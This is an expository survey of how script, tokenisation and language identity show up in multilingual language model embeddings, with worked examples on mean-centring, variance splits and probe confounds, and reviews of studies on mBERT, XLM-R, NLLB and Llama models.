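# Telling what a language model has learned from artefacts of tokenisation and language identity in its embeddings

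## How languages, tokens and scripts show up in a model's embeddings

A multilingual language model is a neural network that learns to predict text in many languages. It represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers, and researchers study these vectors to find out what the model has learned. They check whether "water" and its Japanese translation get similar vectors, which would suggest one shared concept, or they test whether a small classifier trained on the vectors can recover grammar. But the vectors also reflect the alphabet of the text, the way software cut it into pieces, and a component common to everything in the same language. Any of these can raise a score that then looks like evidence of meaning or grammar.

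### From text to tokens

Computers store text as bytes, and the usual encoding, UTF-8, uses more bytes per character for some scripts (writing systems) than for others. An English letter takes one byte, an Arabic letter two and a Chinese character three, as Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models*. Devanagari, the script used to write Hindi, can take even more, because what a reader sees as one written unit may consist of a consonant and several attached signs, at three bytes each.

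A program called a tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, the units the model reads. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary from a large sample of text. It starts with single bytes, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring units into a new unit, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches its intended size. That size is about 100,000 entries for GPT-4's tokeniser and about 200,000 for GPT-4o's. Frequent strings end up as single tokens, while rare strings stay in pieces. Text in a script that hardly occurred in the sample stays close to raw bytes, so a token may hold only part of a character.

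A tokeniser's cuts sometimes follow grammar. Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, give the examples of *gather/ed* and Turkish *araba/lar/ı*, where *araba* means "car" and the rest are endings. But the procedure doesn't guarantee this, and it also allows *gathere/d*. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, tested nine tokenisers on Hindi and Marathi words and found that at most 35% of each tokeniser's cuts inside words fell on a boundary between meaningful parts. The model then receives only an index number for each token, so its input has no record of the token's letters.

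### The same sentence in different numbers of tokens

Fertility is the average number of tokens a tokeniser produces per word. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, computed it as total tokens divided by total words and found that GPT-5's tokeniser produces 1.22 tokens per word in English, 8.97 in Amharic and almost 11 for text in N'Ko, a West African script. Fertility is hard to compare across languages because a word in one language can express much more than a word in another. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, choose not to use it, and cite a single word of Eastern Canadian Inuktitut that means "They wanted to catch a walrus". Somide treats the ratio of two languages' fertilities as the relative number of tokens they need to express the same meaning, which holds only if both languages use the same number of words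 to express it.

Parallel sentences, which are translations of each other, avoid the problem because one can count tokens per sentence instead of per word. Fertility can also refer to this count. The standard collection is FLORES-200, which has about 2,000 sentences professionally translated into some 200 languages. Arimbur and colleagues ran the sentences for every Indian language it covers through several tokenisers. The table gives some of their counts as multiples of the English count. Sarvam-30B is a model from an Indian company that builds for Indian languages.

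| Language and script | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Devanagari | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Mizo, Latin | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Telugu, Telugu | 8.32 | 1.94 | 1.46 |
| Odia, Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali, Ol Chiki | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

The average English sentence in this collection comes to 26 tokens on GPT-4o's tokeniser. Its Odia translation comes to about 130 and its Santali translation to nearly 360. (Arimbur and colleagues have a tokeniser of their own to promote, but anyone can rerun the counts.)

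The tokeniser accounts for most of the gap. The same Telugu sentences take three quarters fewer tokens in the second column than in the first. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru (2026), in *Removable and Irreducible*, found the same drop, and also estimated how much content the sentences hold by compressing their written characters with a general-purpose program. By that estimate, five Indian languages came within 6% of English, so the extra tokens carry almost no extra information. Vocabulary has a similar effect on Amharic, which takes 7.36 times as many tokens per word as English with GPT-5's tokeniser, but 2.47 times as many with that of Google's Gemma 4.

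Better coverage of a script does not remove all the differences in token counts between languages. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet, yet it needs almost twice as many tokens as English with every tokeniser compared. Arnett and colleagues trained roughly 7,000 single-language tokenisers across 97 languages and compared them at matched vocabulary sizes and with the same amount of text. Token counts for parallel sentences still varied widely. How often a language puts spaces between words explained part of the variation, because most tokenisers never merge across a space. Token counts therefore depend on the language as well as the script and the tokeniser.

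### From tokens to vectors

The model has a table with one vector for each token in its vocabulary. This vector is the token's input embedding, and it is the same wherever the token occurs. The input embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position using information from other positions (only earlier ones, in the usual text-generating models), so the vector for "bank" comes to depend on whether the text has been about rivers or loans. Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers in each vector. *Embedding* on its own will mean a vector from inside one of the layers.

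This leaves one vector per token, but most comparisons across languages need one per sentence. For a sentence of T tokens with vectors h₁ to h_T, the most common solution is to take the mean, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T. The main alternative is to use h_T, the last token's vector, because information from every earlier token has flowed into it. Averaging weights all tokens equally, so it dilutes a signal that only a few of them carry, as *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes.

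Neither mean pooling nor last-token pooling is neutral between languages. If a tokeniser splits a name into nine pieces, the name contributes nine vectors to the mean, while a name kept whole contributes one. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) argues that the number of tokens alone changes how similar two such means look. The last token is often a punctuation mark, and Hindi ends sentences with a vertical bar where English uses a full stop.

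Researchers mostly compare vectors using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors (the sum of their number-by-number products) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In most language models, 0.9 is not a high value, because the vectors tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, drew random pairs of vectors from 21 models. At the layers where languages seemed to mix most, the average cosine of these pairs ranged from 0.86 to 0.99.

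A raw cosine similarity needs a baseline. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, subtract the average cosine similarity between unrelated questions, then divide by one minus that average. With a baseline of 0.90, a raw score of 0.95 becomes 0.5, and a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.

Alignment is the degree to which translations have similar embeddings. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) measures it as the average cosine similarity of true translation pairs minus the average over all possible pairings. Another common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two whole sets of vectors rather than individual pairs. It measures how similarly the two sets arrange the same items, on a scale from 0 to 1.

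A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property, such as part of speech, from a model's embeddings. Researchers train it on labelled examples and test it on new ones. High accuracy means that the embeddings contain information that a classifier can use to predict the label, but researchers can't tell from accuracy alone what that information is.

### Three sources of false findings

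Three properties of embeddings can pass for knowledge of meaning or grammar: the writing system, the token distribution and the language offset.

A classifier can tell Japanese from French using a model's embeddings even if the model has learned neither language, because the different scripts produce different tokens. The same language can also be written in different scripts. Many Hindi speakers type Hindi on their phones in Latin letters, and the Latin and Devanagari versions of a sentence share almost no tokens. The number of tokens also changes, and whether it rises or falls depends on the tokeniser. Arimbur and colleagues compared 10,000 Hindi strings with versions that native speakers had rewritten in Latin letters. The Latin versions had 0.40 times as many tokens as the Devanagari with GPT-4's tokeniser, 1.08 times as many with GPT-4o's, and 1.76 times as many with Sarvam-1's, an earlier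 tokeniser for Indian languages.

The token distribution covers which tokens a text uses, how common they are and how many there are. The string *pain* is a word in English and also the French word for bread. If a tokeniser gives it one token, both words start from the same input embedding. Names and digits also produce shared tokens, so two reports in different languages that both mention Paris and 2024 will overlap whether or not they tell the same story. Shani and colleagues add that characters from unrelated words can share tokens merely because they have bytes in common. Frequency matters because a token that rarely occurs in training ends up with a poorly trained vector, which Poelman and colleagues list as a confound. Two languages with little text on the web may then resemble each other only because both consist of rare tokens.

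A clear example of the effect of sequence length comes from just outside the study of embeddings. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) ranks small models of ten languages, each with five vocabulary sizes, by perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. The ranking closely followed the number of tokens, with a rank correlation of −0.93, so models appeared better when the text was split into more tokens. When the study summed the prediction error over whole sentences instead of averaging it per token, the correlation shrank to −0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance.

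The language offset is the part of an embedding that all text in one language shares. Researchers estimate it as that language's mean vector minus the mean over all languages. The offset can lead a multilingual search engine to return mostly Spanish results for a Spanish query, even when the best answer is in German. *LANGSAE EDITING* (2026) traces this bias to the embeddings, which cluster by language, so that a text's nearest neighbours are mostly in its own language.

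Japanese differs from English in its script, tokens and language offset, so a gap between Japanese and English vectors could come from any of the three. Separating them requires cases where they don't all vary together, such as Hindi and Marathi, which are different languages written in the same script, or Hindi written in Devanagari and in Latin script.

### A worked example with two languages and two words

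Suppose that vectors have only two numbers. Language A adds (6, 0) to everything and language B adds (0, 6). In both languages the meaning "water" contributes (1, 1) and the meaning "fire" contributes (−1, −1). The four words then have these vectors:

- A-water (7, 1) and A-fire (5, −1)
- B-water (1, 7) and B-fire (−1, 5)

For A-water and A-fire, the dot product is 7 × 5 − 1 × 1 = 34. The product of their lengths, √50 and √26, is about 36.06, so the cosine is 0.94. For A-water and B-water, the dot product is 7 + 7 = 14 and the product of the lengths is 50, so the cosine is 0.28. Anyone who ranked neighbours by raw cosine would conclude that A's word for water is nearly a synonym of its word for fire and has little to do with B's word for water.

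Mean-centring subtracts from each vector the mean of its own language, which is (6, 0) for A and (0, 6) for B. Both words for water become (1, 1), and both words for fire become (−1, −1), which has a cosine of −1 with water. Using each language's own mean matters. Global centring subtracts one mean for all languages, here (3, 3), and turns A-water into (4, −2), A-fire into (2, −4) and B-water into (−2, 4). Water and fire in A still have a cosine of 0.8, while the two words for water now have a cosine of −0.8. Global centring does not remove the language offsets as researchers estimate them, which are (3, −3) for A and (−3, 3) for B.

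The sums are this neat because the example assumes that the languages share their meaning vectors and differ only by a constant. Real models at least show the first half of the pattern, in that texts cluster strongly by language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, and computed mean embeddings in Llama 3.2 1B. At the first, middle and last layers, 98 to 99% of sentences lay nearest to the average of their own language. The study covers only one small model and three closely related languages, and the test favours this result, because averaging over so many sentences cancels out their particular content and leaves little but language. For the second half of the pattern, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific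 Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models*, report that mean-centring reduced the cosine of mismatched descriptions in different languages from 0.65 and 0.81, in two models, to about zero.

### A worked example with a probe

A typological feature is a structural property that linguists use to classify languages, such as the position of the verb. Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 sentences in each of six languages. Japanese, Korean and Hindi normally put the verb at the end of the sentence, while English, French and Spanish normally put it before the object. The researcher trains a probe to predict "verb-final or not" from the sentence embeddings, and it scores 100% on new sentences from the same six languages. The researcher might then report that the model represents word order.

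But the three verb-final languages are also the three that do not use the Latin alphabet, so a probe that detected only whether the script was Latin would make no mistakes either. More sentences would not help, because for word order the sample is six languages, not 6,000 sentences. Of the 20 ways to choose three languages out of six, two split the sample exactly by script, so a random label that divided the languages three and three would match the script one time in ten.

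Language identity can cause the same problem as script. If the embeddings of each language form their own cluster, a probe can learn any of the 20 labellings by attaching one answer to each of the six clusters. A linear probe can easily do this in 2,048 dimensions. If the researcher keeps Turkish and Russian out of training, a probe that relies on script alone will get both wrong. Turkish is verb-final and uses the Latin alphabet, while Russian usually puts the verb before the object and uses Cyrillic.

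### The views in dispute

Researchers interpret such scores differently. Some hold that models share meaning across languages and add an offset for each language, as in the example of water and fire, so the distortion is real but simple to subtract. Others think that embeddings follow surface form (scripts and tokens) more closely than language or meaning. Still others object to the word "artefact" because a model has to produce text in the right language and script, so they count tokenisation and language identity as part of what it has learned. A more sceptical position, compatible with any of these, is that nobody can interpret a similarity or a probe's accuracy without a null model. This is a version of the data or the model that lacks the structure in question but keeps the other properties, and it shows what score arises without that structure.

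## The view that models share meaning across languages, plus an offset for each language

The idea of shared meaning plus a constant offset for each language comes from work on multilingual BERT, which Google trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, mainly to guess hidden words. The training didn't label the language of a text or pair sentences with their translations, so nobody deliberately built in whatever the languages share in this model.

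### Multilingual BERT and the constant shift

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, first tested cross-lingual transfer, meaning a gain in one language from training on another. They trained the model to label parts of speech in Urdu, which uses the Arabic script, and tested it on Hindi, which uses Devanagari. It got 91% right, although it had seen no labelled words in Devanagari. They also trained models to find names in one language and tested them in others. An English-only BERT scored near zero across scripts, while multilingual BERT scored between 40% and 70% even for language pairs with almost no tokens in common. Transfer was weaker from English to Japanese, where part-of-speech accuracy was 49%, which they attributed to the different word order. On text that mixes Hindi and English, accuracy fell from 87% to 50% when the Hindi was written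 in Latin letters instead of Devanagari.

To test the offset more directly, they took 5,000 English sentences with German translations, averaged the token vectors of each sentence, and computed the average difference between a German vector and its English counterpart. Then they added this average difference to every English vector and looked for the nearest German vector. It was the right translation more than half the time in all but the lowest layers. A random guess would be right 0.02% of the time. Accuracy varied across layers in a similar way for English–Russian and Urdu–Hindi. The average difference between translations equals the difference between the two languages' means, so this procedure amounts to mean-centring both languages.

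In *How Language-Neutral is Multilingual BERT?* (2019), Libovický, Rosa and Fraser called the offset a "constant shift" and tested mean-centring on several tasks. They extended the work to XLM-R, a similar model trained on more text, in *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations* (2020). Their main test was to find a sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates, with results averaged over all 30 directions between Czech, English, French, German, Hindi and Russian.

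| Model | Raw vectors | After mean-centring | After a fitted linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT | 77.6% | 83.8% | 98.3% |
| XLM-R | 88.3% | 92.3% | 99.6% |

Centring removed about a quarter of multilingual BERT's errors and a third of XLM-R's without using any translations. The last column shows the results for a map into the English vectors, fitted on a few thousand translated sentences. The map can rotate and stretch vectors as well as shift them, and it removed nearly all the errors. So the vectors for different languages hold the same information in a form that a simple map can line up, but a constant shift is only part of that map.

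Centred vectors can pick out a sentence's translation from thousands of unrelated sentences, but the cosine between them is a poor measure of translation quality. Libovický and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a sentence and its machine translation predicts how many corrections the translation needs. Even after centring, the correlation was 0.005, while a model trained on the same vectors to make this prediction reached 0.42.

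The two papers report the same retrieval scores for multilingual BERT but disagree about language identification. In the 2019 paper, centring cut a classifier's accuracy at identifying the language from 91.9% to 28.5%. In the 2020 paper, it cut accuracy from 96.0% to 85.3%. The retrieval gain is the firmer evidence here, and how much language identity survives centring is a separate question.

### XLM-R in 88 languages

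Retrieval depends only on which vector is nearest, but Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, compared the overall shape of each language's cloud of vectors in XLM-R. For each of 88 languages, they took 262,000 token vectors from web text, subtracted the language's mean, and found the directions along which the vectors varied most. A median of 335 directions out of 768 was enough to capture most of the variation. When they projected each language's vectors onto its own directions, the model's predictions became only slightly worse.

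They then projected language A's vectors onto the subspace spanned by language B's directions. Predictions became much worse when this subspace passed through B's mean. When they shifted it to pass through A's mean, predictions in the middle layers were only moderately worse than with A's own directions. The two conditions differ only in the mean, so in those layers much of the difference between two languages is a difference between their mean vectors.

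Comparing the clouds directly leads to the same conclusion. In layers six to eleven, the average difference between two languages' centred clouds was equivalent to rotating one cloud by less than five degrees, or to stretching and squeezing it along its axes by a factor of less than 1.6. For Spanish and Chinese in layer eight, the difference was equivalent to a rotation of two degrees or a stretching factor of 1.53.

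Chang and colleagues also showed that the means affect the model's predictions. Adding B's mean minus A's mean to the vectors of a text in A made the model predict more tokens from B's vocabulary. When they combined this shift with flattening onto B's directions, the share of predicted tokens from B rose from 10% to 47%, and the share from A fell from 75% to 21%.

Two clouds can have the same shape but different meanings in the same place. The web texts were not translations of each other, and the comparison of shapes would have given the same result if "water" in one language sat where "fire" sits in another. Along certain directions, however, nouns, verbs and adjectives from all languages formed the same clusters, although XLM-R's input does not label parts of speech. This is a correspondence between languages beyond similar shape, though it is far from shared concepts. The paper also notes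 that its sample may exaggerate the similarity, since 52 of the 88 languages are Indo-European, two are African and none is Native American.

### The additive model

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, states the view as an equation. Suppose we have one vector e(c, l) for each of M concepts in each of N languages. Then

e(c, l) = m + a(c) + b(l) + r(c, l)

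with these estimates:

- m, the grand mean, is the average of all M × N vectors.
- a(c), the concept, is the average of concept c over all languages, minus m.
- b(l), the language offset, is the average of language l over all concepts, minus m.
- r(c, l), the residual, is whatever remains.

If every language has a vector for every concept, the squared distances from the grand mean split exactly into three parts:

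Σ‖e(c, l) − m‖² = N Σ‖a(c)‖² + M Σ‖b(l)‖² + Σ‖r(c, l)‖²

Dividing each part by the total gives its share of the variance. In the example of water and fire, the total is 80, of which the concepts account for 8, the offsets for 72 and the residual for 0. Language therefore accounts for 90% of the variance, even though the two languages share their meanings perfectly. Every vector in that example also lies nearest to its own language's average. This view thus predicts Martins and Dunn's finding, which they repeated on transcripts of TED talks, that nearly all sentences in a Llama model lie nearest to their own language's average.

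Anyone can split any table of vectors into a concept part, a language part and a residual, so the split alone is not evidence. With random vectors for 101 concepts in 135 languages, concepts would account for 0.7% of the variance on average, languages for 1.0% and the residual for 98.3%, in proportion to their degrees of freedom (100, 134 and 13,400 out of 13,634). The further the residual for real embeddings falls below 98.3%, the better the additive model fits.

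*ReCoVeR the Target Language* (2025) computes the same estimate of the offset from parallel text and uses it to steer a model towards answering in a chosen language. The method assumes that averaging over languages leaves only content.

### 101 concepts in 135 languages

Mathewson applied the model to the 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, Meta's system for translating between 200 languages. The study uses only the encoder, the half that reads the source text. The encoder has 12 layers and uses vectors of 1,024 numbers. The concepts come from the Swadesh list, a set of basic words for body parts, animals, simple actions and the like, which linguists chose because languages seldom borrow them.

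The encoder processed each word twice, once alone and once in the English carrier sentence "I saw a … near the river." In both cases the vector is the mean over the word's own tokens, so the English words aren't averaged in, though they still influence the vector through the encoder's layers.

| Share of variance | Bare words | English carrier sentence | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 44.7% | 64.4% | 0.7% |
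| Language offset | 25.7% | 3.8% | 1.0% |
| Residual | 29.6% | 31.8% | 98.3% |

Concepts take the largest share with or without the carrier sentence, which strongly supports the view in this model. The size of the offset is harder to estimate. The carrier sentence gives all 135 languages the same English context, which alone should pull their averages together. It's also an odd input for NLLB, because the source-language tag names Hindi or Amharic, for example, while all but one of the words are English. Using bare words may instead inflate the offset. The tag is then nearly all the context, so some of the 25.7% may come from the tag rather than from anything the encoder derives from the word. Neither figure can be taken as an estimate for ordinary sentences, and Mathewson recommends repeating the study on FLORES-200.

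The offsets vary along fewer directions than the concepts do. By a standard measure of effective dimensionality, the offsets occupy about 13 dimensions on bare words and the concepts about 39.

The residual is larger than the offset in both conditions, so the offset varies from concept to concept. The residual is also partly systematic. Mathewson compared the residuals of 15 related pairs, such as man and woman or eat and drink, within each language. Their average cosine was 0.17 in the carrier sentence and 0.23 on bare words, compared with about zero for seven unrelated pairs. When a language's word for "man" departs from the additive prediction, its word for "woman" tends to depart in a similar direction. An accurate model would need offsets that vary by area of meaning.

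### What the distance ratio measures

Mathewson divides the mean cosine distance (one minus the cosine) between the averages of different concepts by the mean cosine distance between words for the same concept in different languages. Mean-centring raises this ratio, the headline result, from 1.15 to 2.46 on bare words (a 2.14-fold gain) and from 2.25 to 2.69 in the carrier sentence.

Part of the gain on bare words follows from the arithmetic of centring. Centring makes the M concept vectors a(c) add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length equals the sum of the vectors' own squared lengths plus the M(M − 1) dot products between different concepts. If every vector has length 1, the squared lengths add up to M, so the dot products add up to −M and average −1/(M − 1). For 101 concepts, the average cosine is therefore −0.01 and the average cosine distance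 is 1.01. Real concept vectors differ in length, so this is approximate, but the numerator is about 1.01 whatever the model has learned.

We can check this against the published figures. Mean-centring gives a ratio of 2.46 and a distance within concepts of 0.411. Global centring, which leaves the offsets in place, gives a ratio of 1.76 and a distance of 0.574. The product of the ratio and the distance is 1.01 in both cases.

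The 2.14-fold gain comes from two steps. Moving the origin to the grand mean raises the ratio from 1.15 to 1.76, a factor of 1.53. Removing the language offsets, the only step that concerns languages, then raises it to 2.46, a factor of 1.40.

The result is easier to read as an average similarity between translations. Words for the same concept have a mean cosine of 0.43 with global centring and 0.59 with mean-centring within each language. The 0.59 is high, since words for unrelated concepts in different languages average about zero after mean-centring, and the centring itself doesn't guarantee a high value. But it is the same finding as the variance split, not additional evidence, because concepts account for 44.7 of the 74.3 parts of variance that remain once the language offsets are removed, or 0.60.

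The baseline for the ratio also follows from arithmetic. Mathewson shuffled the concept labels within each language, so that one language's "water" might share a group with another's "dog", and got 1.01. For centred vectors from any model, the average distance within a shuffled group is about 1 and the distance between group averages is 1.01. The 1.01 baseline is therefore right for the centred ratio of 2.46. It is too high for the raw ratio of 1.15, because without centring, the averages of 135 unrelated words would nearly coincide and the shuffled ratio would be close to zero. The raw vectors are thus better organised by concept than comparing 1.15 with 1.01 suggests.

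The same caution applies to current vision-language models. Zheng and colleagues used 4,146 image descriptions in several languages and compared the cosine of matching descriptions with that of mismatched ones. Mean-centring widened the gap from 0.18 to 0.66 in one model and from 0.09 to 0.69 in another. Centring forces the mismatched cosine to zero, and it also lowered the matching cosine, from about 0.83 to 0.66 in the first model and from 0.90 to 0.69 in the second. The gap widened only because the mismatched cosine fell further. Retrieval is more informative. The models picked out the matching description in another language about 98% of the time, although the shared image may account for some of that.

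### Script, fertility and borrowed words

If shared letters or tokens produced the similarity between translations, it should be weaker for pairs of languages with different scripts. Mathewson recomputed the distance within concepts using only those pairs. The last column of the table gives each centred ratio as a mean cosine, assuming a numerator of 1.01.

| Vectors | Raw ratio | Ratio after mean-centring | Mean cosine of translations after centring |
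|---|---|---|---|
| Bare words, all pairs | 1.15 | 2.46 | 0.59 |
| Bare words, different scripts | 1.15 | 2.60 | 0.61 |
| Carrier sentence, all pairs | 2.25 | 2.69 | 0.62 |
| Carrier sentence, different scripts | 2.47 | 2.94 | 0.66 |

Translations in different scripts are, if anything, slightly closer than translations in general. This is the study's best evidence against the match coming from surface form. The small advantage may be related to training data. Mathewson found that 40 widely supported national languages lie closer to the other languages than the remaining 95 do (a mean distance of 0.24 against 0.30), and many languages with little text use the Latin alphabet.

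The evidence on fertility is more mixed. For each concept, Mathewson averaged the cosine similarity between embeddings over all pairs of languages, after subtracting the grand mean and removing the three strongest directions in the data. The scores run from 0.12 for "louse" to 0.91 for "night". Words for people and nature score highest and pronouns lowest. The type of concept accounts for 25% of the variation in scores, and its effect remains after controlling for fertility and word length. Among the 92 languages in Latin script, similarity of spelling explains about 1% of the variation and fertility about 4%, though the fertility result is not quite distinguishable from chance.

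Fertility does matter in a second comparison. The vectors for concrete nouns from the Swadesh list were more similar across 39 languages than those for 60 other nouns such as "hammer" and "basket", with mean cosines of 0.83 and 0.78. But the Swadesh nouns also took fewer tokens, 1.73 per word against 2.21. Once Mathewson included fertility in the analysis, membership of the list no longer made a detectable difference. Without that control, a researcher could have concluded that the model represents humanity's core vocabulary in a special way. These analyses treat each concept as one data point averaged over languages, so they can help explain why "night" matches better than "louse", but not why some languages match the rest better than others do.

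Borrowed words inflate similarity. Across languages, sixty modern words such as "coffee", "radio" and "internet" had a mean cosine of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the Swadesh list, and their spellings were twice as similar.

### Colexification and colour terms

Two further checks compare the vectors with facts that linguists have collected independently. The first uses colexification, where a language has one word for two concepts, such as bark and skin. Mathewson looked up all 5,050 pairs of the 101 concepts in a database of colexifications. In the carrier sentence, pairs that share a word in at least three language families had a mean cosine of 0.37 within a language, compared with 0.29 for pairs that never share a word. Leaving out languages where the two concepts share a word didn't change the difference, so identical strings don't explain it. Over all pairs, the rank correlation between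 cosine and the number of families with a shared word is weak, at 0.13, though it reaches 0.32 among concepts of the same type.

The result shows that the arrangement of concepts follows relations of meaning that recur across the world's languages. It is weaker evidence of how the model learned that arrangement. Concepts that share a word are usually related, so embeddings from a single language would also place many of them close together. Translation data could also produce the effect directly, because if a language has one word for bark and skin, its translated sentences will pair that word with both English words.

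The colour check is based on Brent Berlin and Paul Kay's 1969 proposal that languages acquire basic colour words in a roughly fixed order, starting with black and white, then red, and ending with words such as purple, pink and orange. For each of eleven colour terms, Mathewson averaged the vectors over all the languages, then found the direction along which these averages differ most, which accounts for 23% of their variance. The order of the terms along this direction closely follows Berlin and Kay's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for words in the carrier sentence and 0.91 for the words alone.

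Those correlations use ten words and leave out grey, which has no fixed place in the order. With grey included and word length controlled for, the correlation is 0.70 in the carrier sentence and 0.63 on bare words. But length is only a stand-in for frequency, which could still explain the correlation, since words for black and white are common in most languages and words for purple are rarer. The rank correlation reaches 0.81 after the first of the encoder's twelve layers, which is also consistent with a simple property like frequency. I give this check much less weight than the one on scripts.

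The study also makes this kind of comparison between languages instead of concepts. Within subfamilies such as Slavic or Bantu, languages whose basic words sound alike also have similar vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.65. The correlation is still about 0.6 for the 53 related pairs that use different scripts. It disappears between unrelated families, where hardly any words sound alike.

### Changing the concept and the language separately

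Beating a shuffled-label baseline shows only that the languages correspond in some way. Borrowed words, a shared English context or training on translations would also produce this result. Training on translations is the hardest of these to rule out for NLLB, because Meta trained it to translate, which is close to training it to give translations similar vectors. Evidence that shared meaning arises more generally has to come from other models, such as multilingual BERT, XLM-R and general-purpose chat models.

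In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) tested Meta's general-purpose model Llama 2 by patching, which means copying vectors from one run of a model into another. They prompted the model to translate a word such as "lemon" from French into Chinese. At the position of the French word, they replaced the vectors with those for "book", averaged over prompts with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as input languages. The model then produced the Chinese word for "book".

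Averaging vectors across languages tests the additive model. If each vector is a concept plus a language offset, the average keeps the concept and blends the offsets. If concept and language are entangled, the model shouldn't be able to use the average. The averaged vector worked better than one from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages brought no such gain, so the benefit came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues saw the same improvement in other models, including Llama 2 70B and Qwen 1.5. The words were simple, drawable nouns, and averaging requires only that the vectors be similar enough, so its success doesn't show that each language has a constant offset.

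*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) applied patching to 26 stages in the training of EuroLLM, a model for European languages whose training text includes translations, using 256 pairs of nouns. Patching worked from early in training, and worked better for languages with a larger share of the training text. Reading the outputs by hand showed that some improvements had nothing to do with better concepts. Asked to translate French *coin*, which means "corner", the unpatched model tends to copy it as English "coin". A patched vector can stop this copying, which raises accuracy even though the model understands the word no better.

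These experiments change the concept and keep the output language. Zheng and colleagues did the reverse in InternVL3.5, a vision-language model, by moving its vectors from the mean of one language towards the English mean. Shifting the vectors in a middle layer by only 0.3% of their length switched every Japanese, Korean and Vietnamese answer to English, and the answers still mentioned about 54% of the objects in the pictures. When they also added the opposite shift in the upper layers, 70% to 100% of answers returned to the original language, but the share of objects mentioned fell from 52% to 8%. If the offset were only a label attached to an otherwise unchanged meaning, the second shift should have undone the first with much less loss of content.

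## The view that embeddings follow writing systems and tokens more than language

Some researchers think that what looks like a representation of Hindi is mostly a response to Devanagari and the tokens it produces. If so, Hindi written in Latin letters should differ from ordinary Hindi almost as much as another language does. If an embedding is instead a shared meaning plus a language offset, the change of script should alter it very little, because the meaning and the language stay the same.

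### A family tree from shared tokens

Singh, McCann and colleagues (2019) made an early case for this view in *BERT is Not an Interlingua and the Bias of Tokenization*. They argued that multilingual BERT doesn't have an interlingua, which is a representation common to all languages. They took 15,000 short texts in 28 languages, using Google Translate for 14 of the languages, and compared the languages in pairs at every layer. They measured similarity with PWCCA (projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis), which finds directions along which two sets of vectors vary together and takes a weighted average of the correlations. They then built a tree by joining the most similar languages into groups, and the groups into larger groups.

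From the sixth layer up, the tree closely resembled the one linguists draw. Azerbaijani, Kazakh, Turkish and Uzbek, which are related but don't all use the same script, formed one group. The trees from the first five layers were worse and often left Kazakh, which is written in Cyrillic, outside that group.

Singh and colleagues also built trees without the model, by counting how many tokens the texts of two languages share. With BERT's own tokeniser, the tree was almost identical to the one from the early layers. Splitting the text at spaces instead put the Romance and Germanic languages in completely separate branches. Splitting it into single characters grouped all the languages in Latin script together, whatever their family.

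A table of shared tokens, with no neural network, recovers much of the language family tree, so it is a useful baseline for claims that a model has learned how languages are related. The later layers do better than this baseline because they group Kazakh with Turkish, which counts against a strong version of the view. Singh and colleagues didn't retrain BERT with other tokenisers, so their comparison concerns the information in the tokens, not how another tokeniser would have changed the model. Measuring that effect would take controlled training runs.

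The title of Singh and colleagues' paper rests on a different result, that translations become less similar in deeper layers. Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, traced this decline to the method. Singh and colleagues had represented each text by the vector of a marker token that BERT puts at the start of its input. Del and Fishel found the decline only when they used this vector with the similarity measure PWCCA. When they averaged over all tokens instead, or used another measure, CKA, the languages became more similar towards the middle layers. In the earliest layers, the marker's vector is nearly the same for every sentence and almost never identifies the right translation, so the high similarity there had little to do with content. *Cross-lingual Similarity of Multilingual Representations Revisited* (2022) later reported the same convergence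 in larger models and with other training objectives. Del and Fishel's tree put Hindi and Urdu, which are closely related but use different scripts, together on a separate branch.

### Scripts in the input embeddings

A token's writing system is easiest to detect in the input embeddings, before the first layer. Wen-Yi and Mimno (2023), in *Hyperpolyglot LLMs*, studied these embeddings in XLM-R-XL and mT5-XL, two multilingual models with about 3.5 billion parameters each. They labelled each token by the Unicode category of most of its characters, which for letters is the writing system. Then they trained a linear classifier to recognise each category, using balanced data on which guessing would be right half the time. Average accuracy was 99.24% for XLM-R-XL and 93.32% for mT5-XL.

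Both scores are high, but the two models arrange their tokens differently. A token's 50 nearest neighbours span an average of 1.64 writing systems in XLM-R-XL and 7.61 in mT5-XL. The neighbours of "Nike" in XLM-R-XL are mostly other names in Latin letters, such as Adidas, Sony and Samsung. In mT5-XL they include "Nike" in Japanese, Arabic and Korean script.
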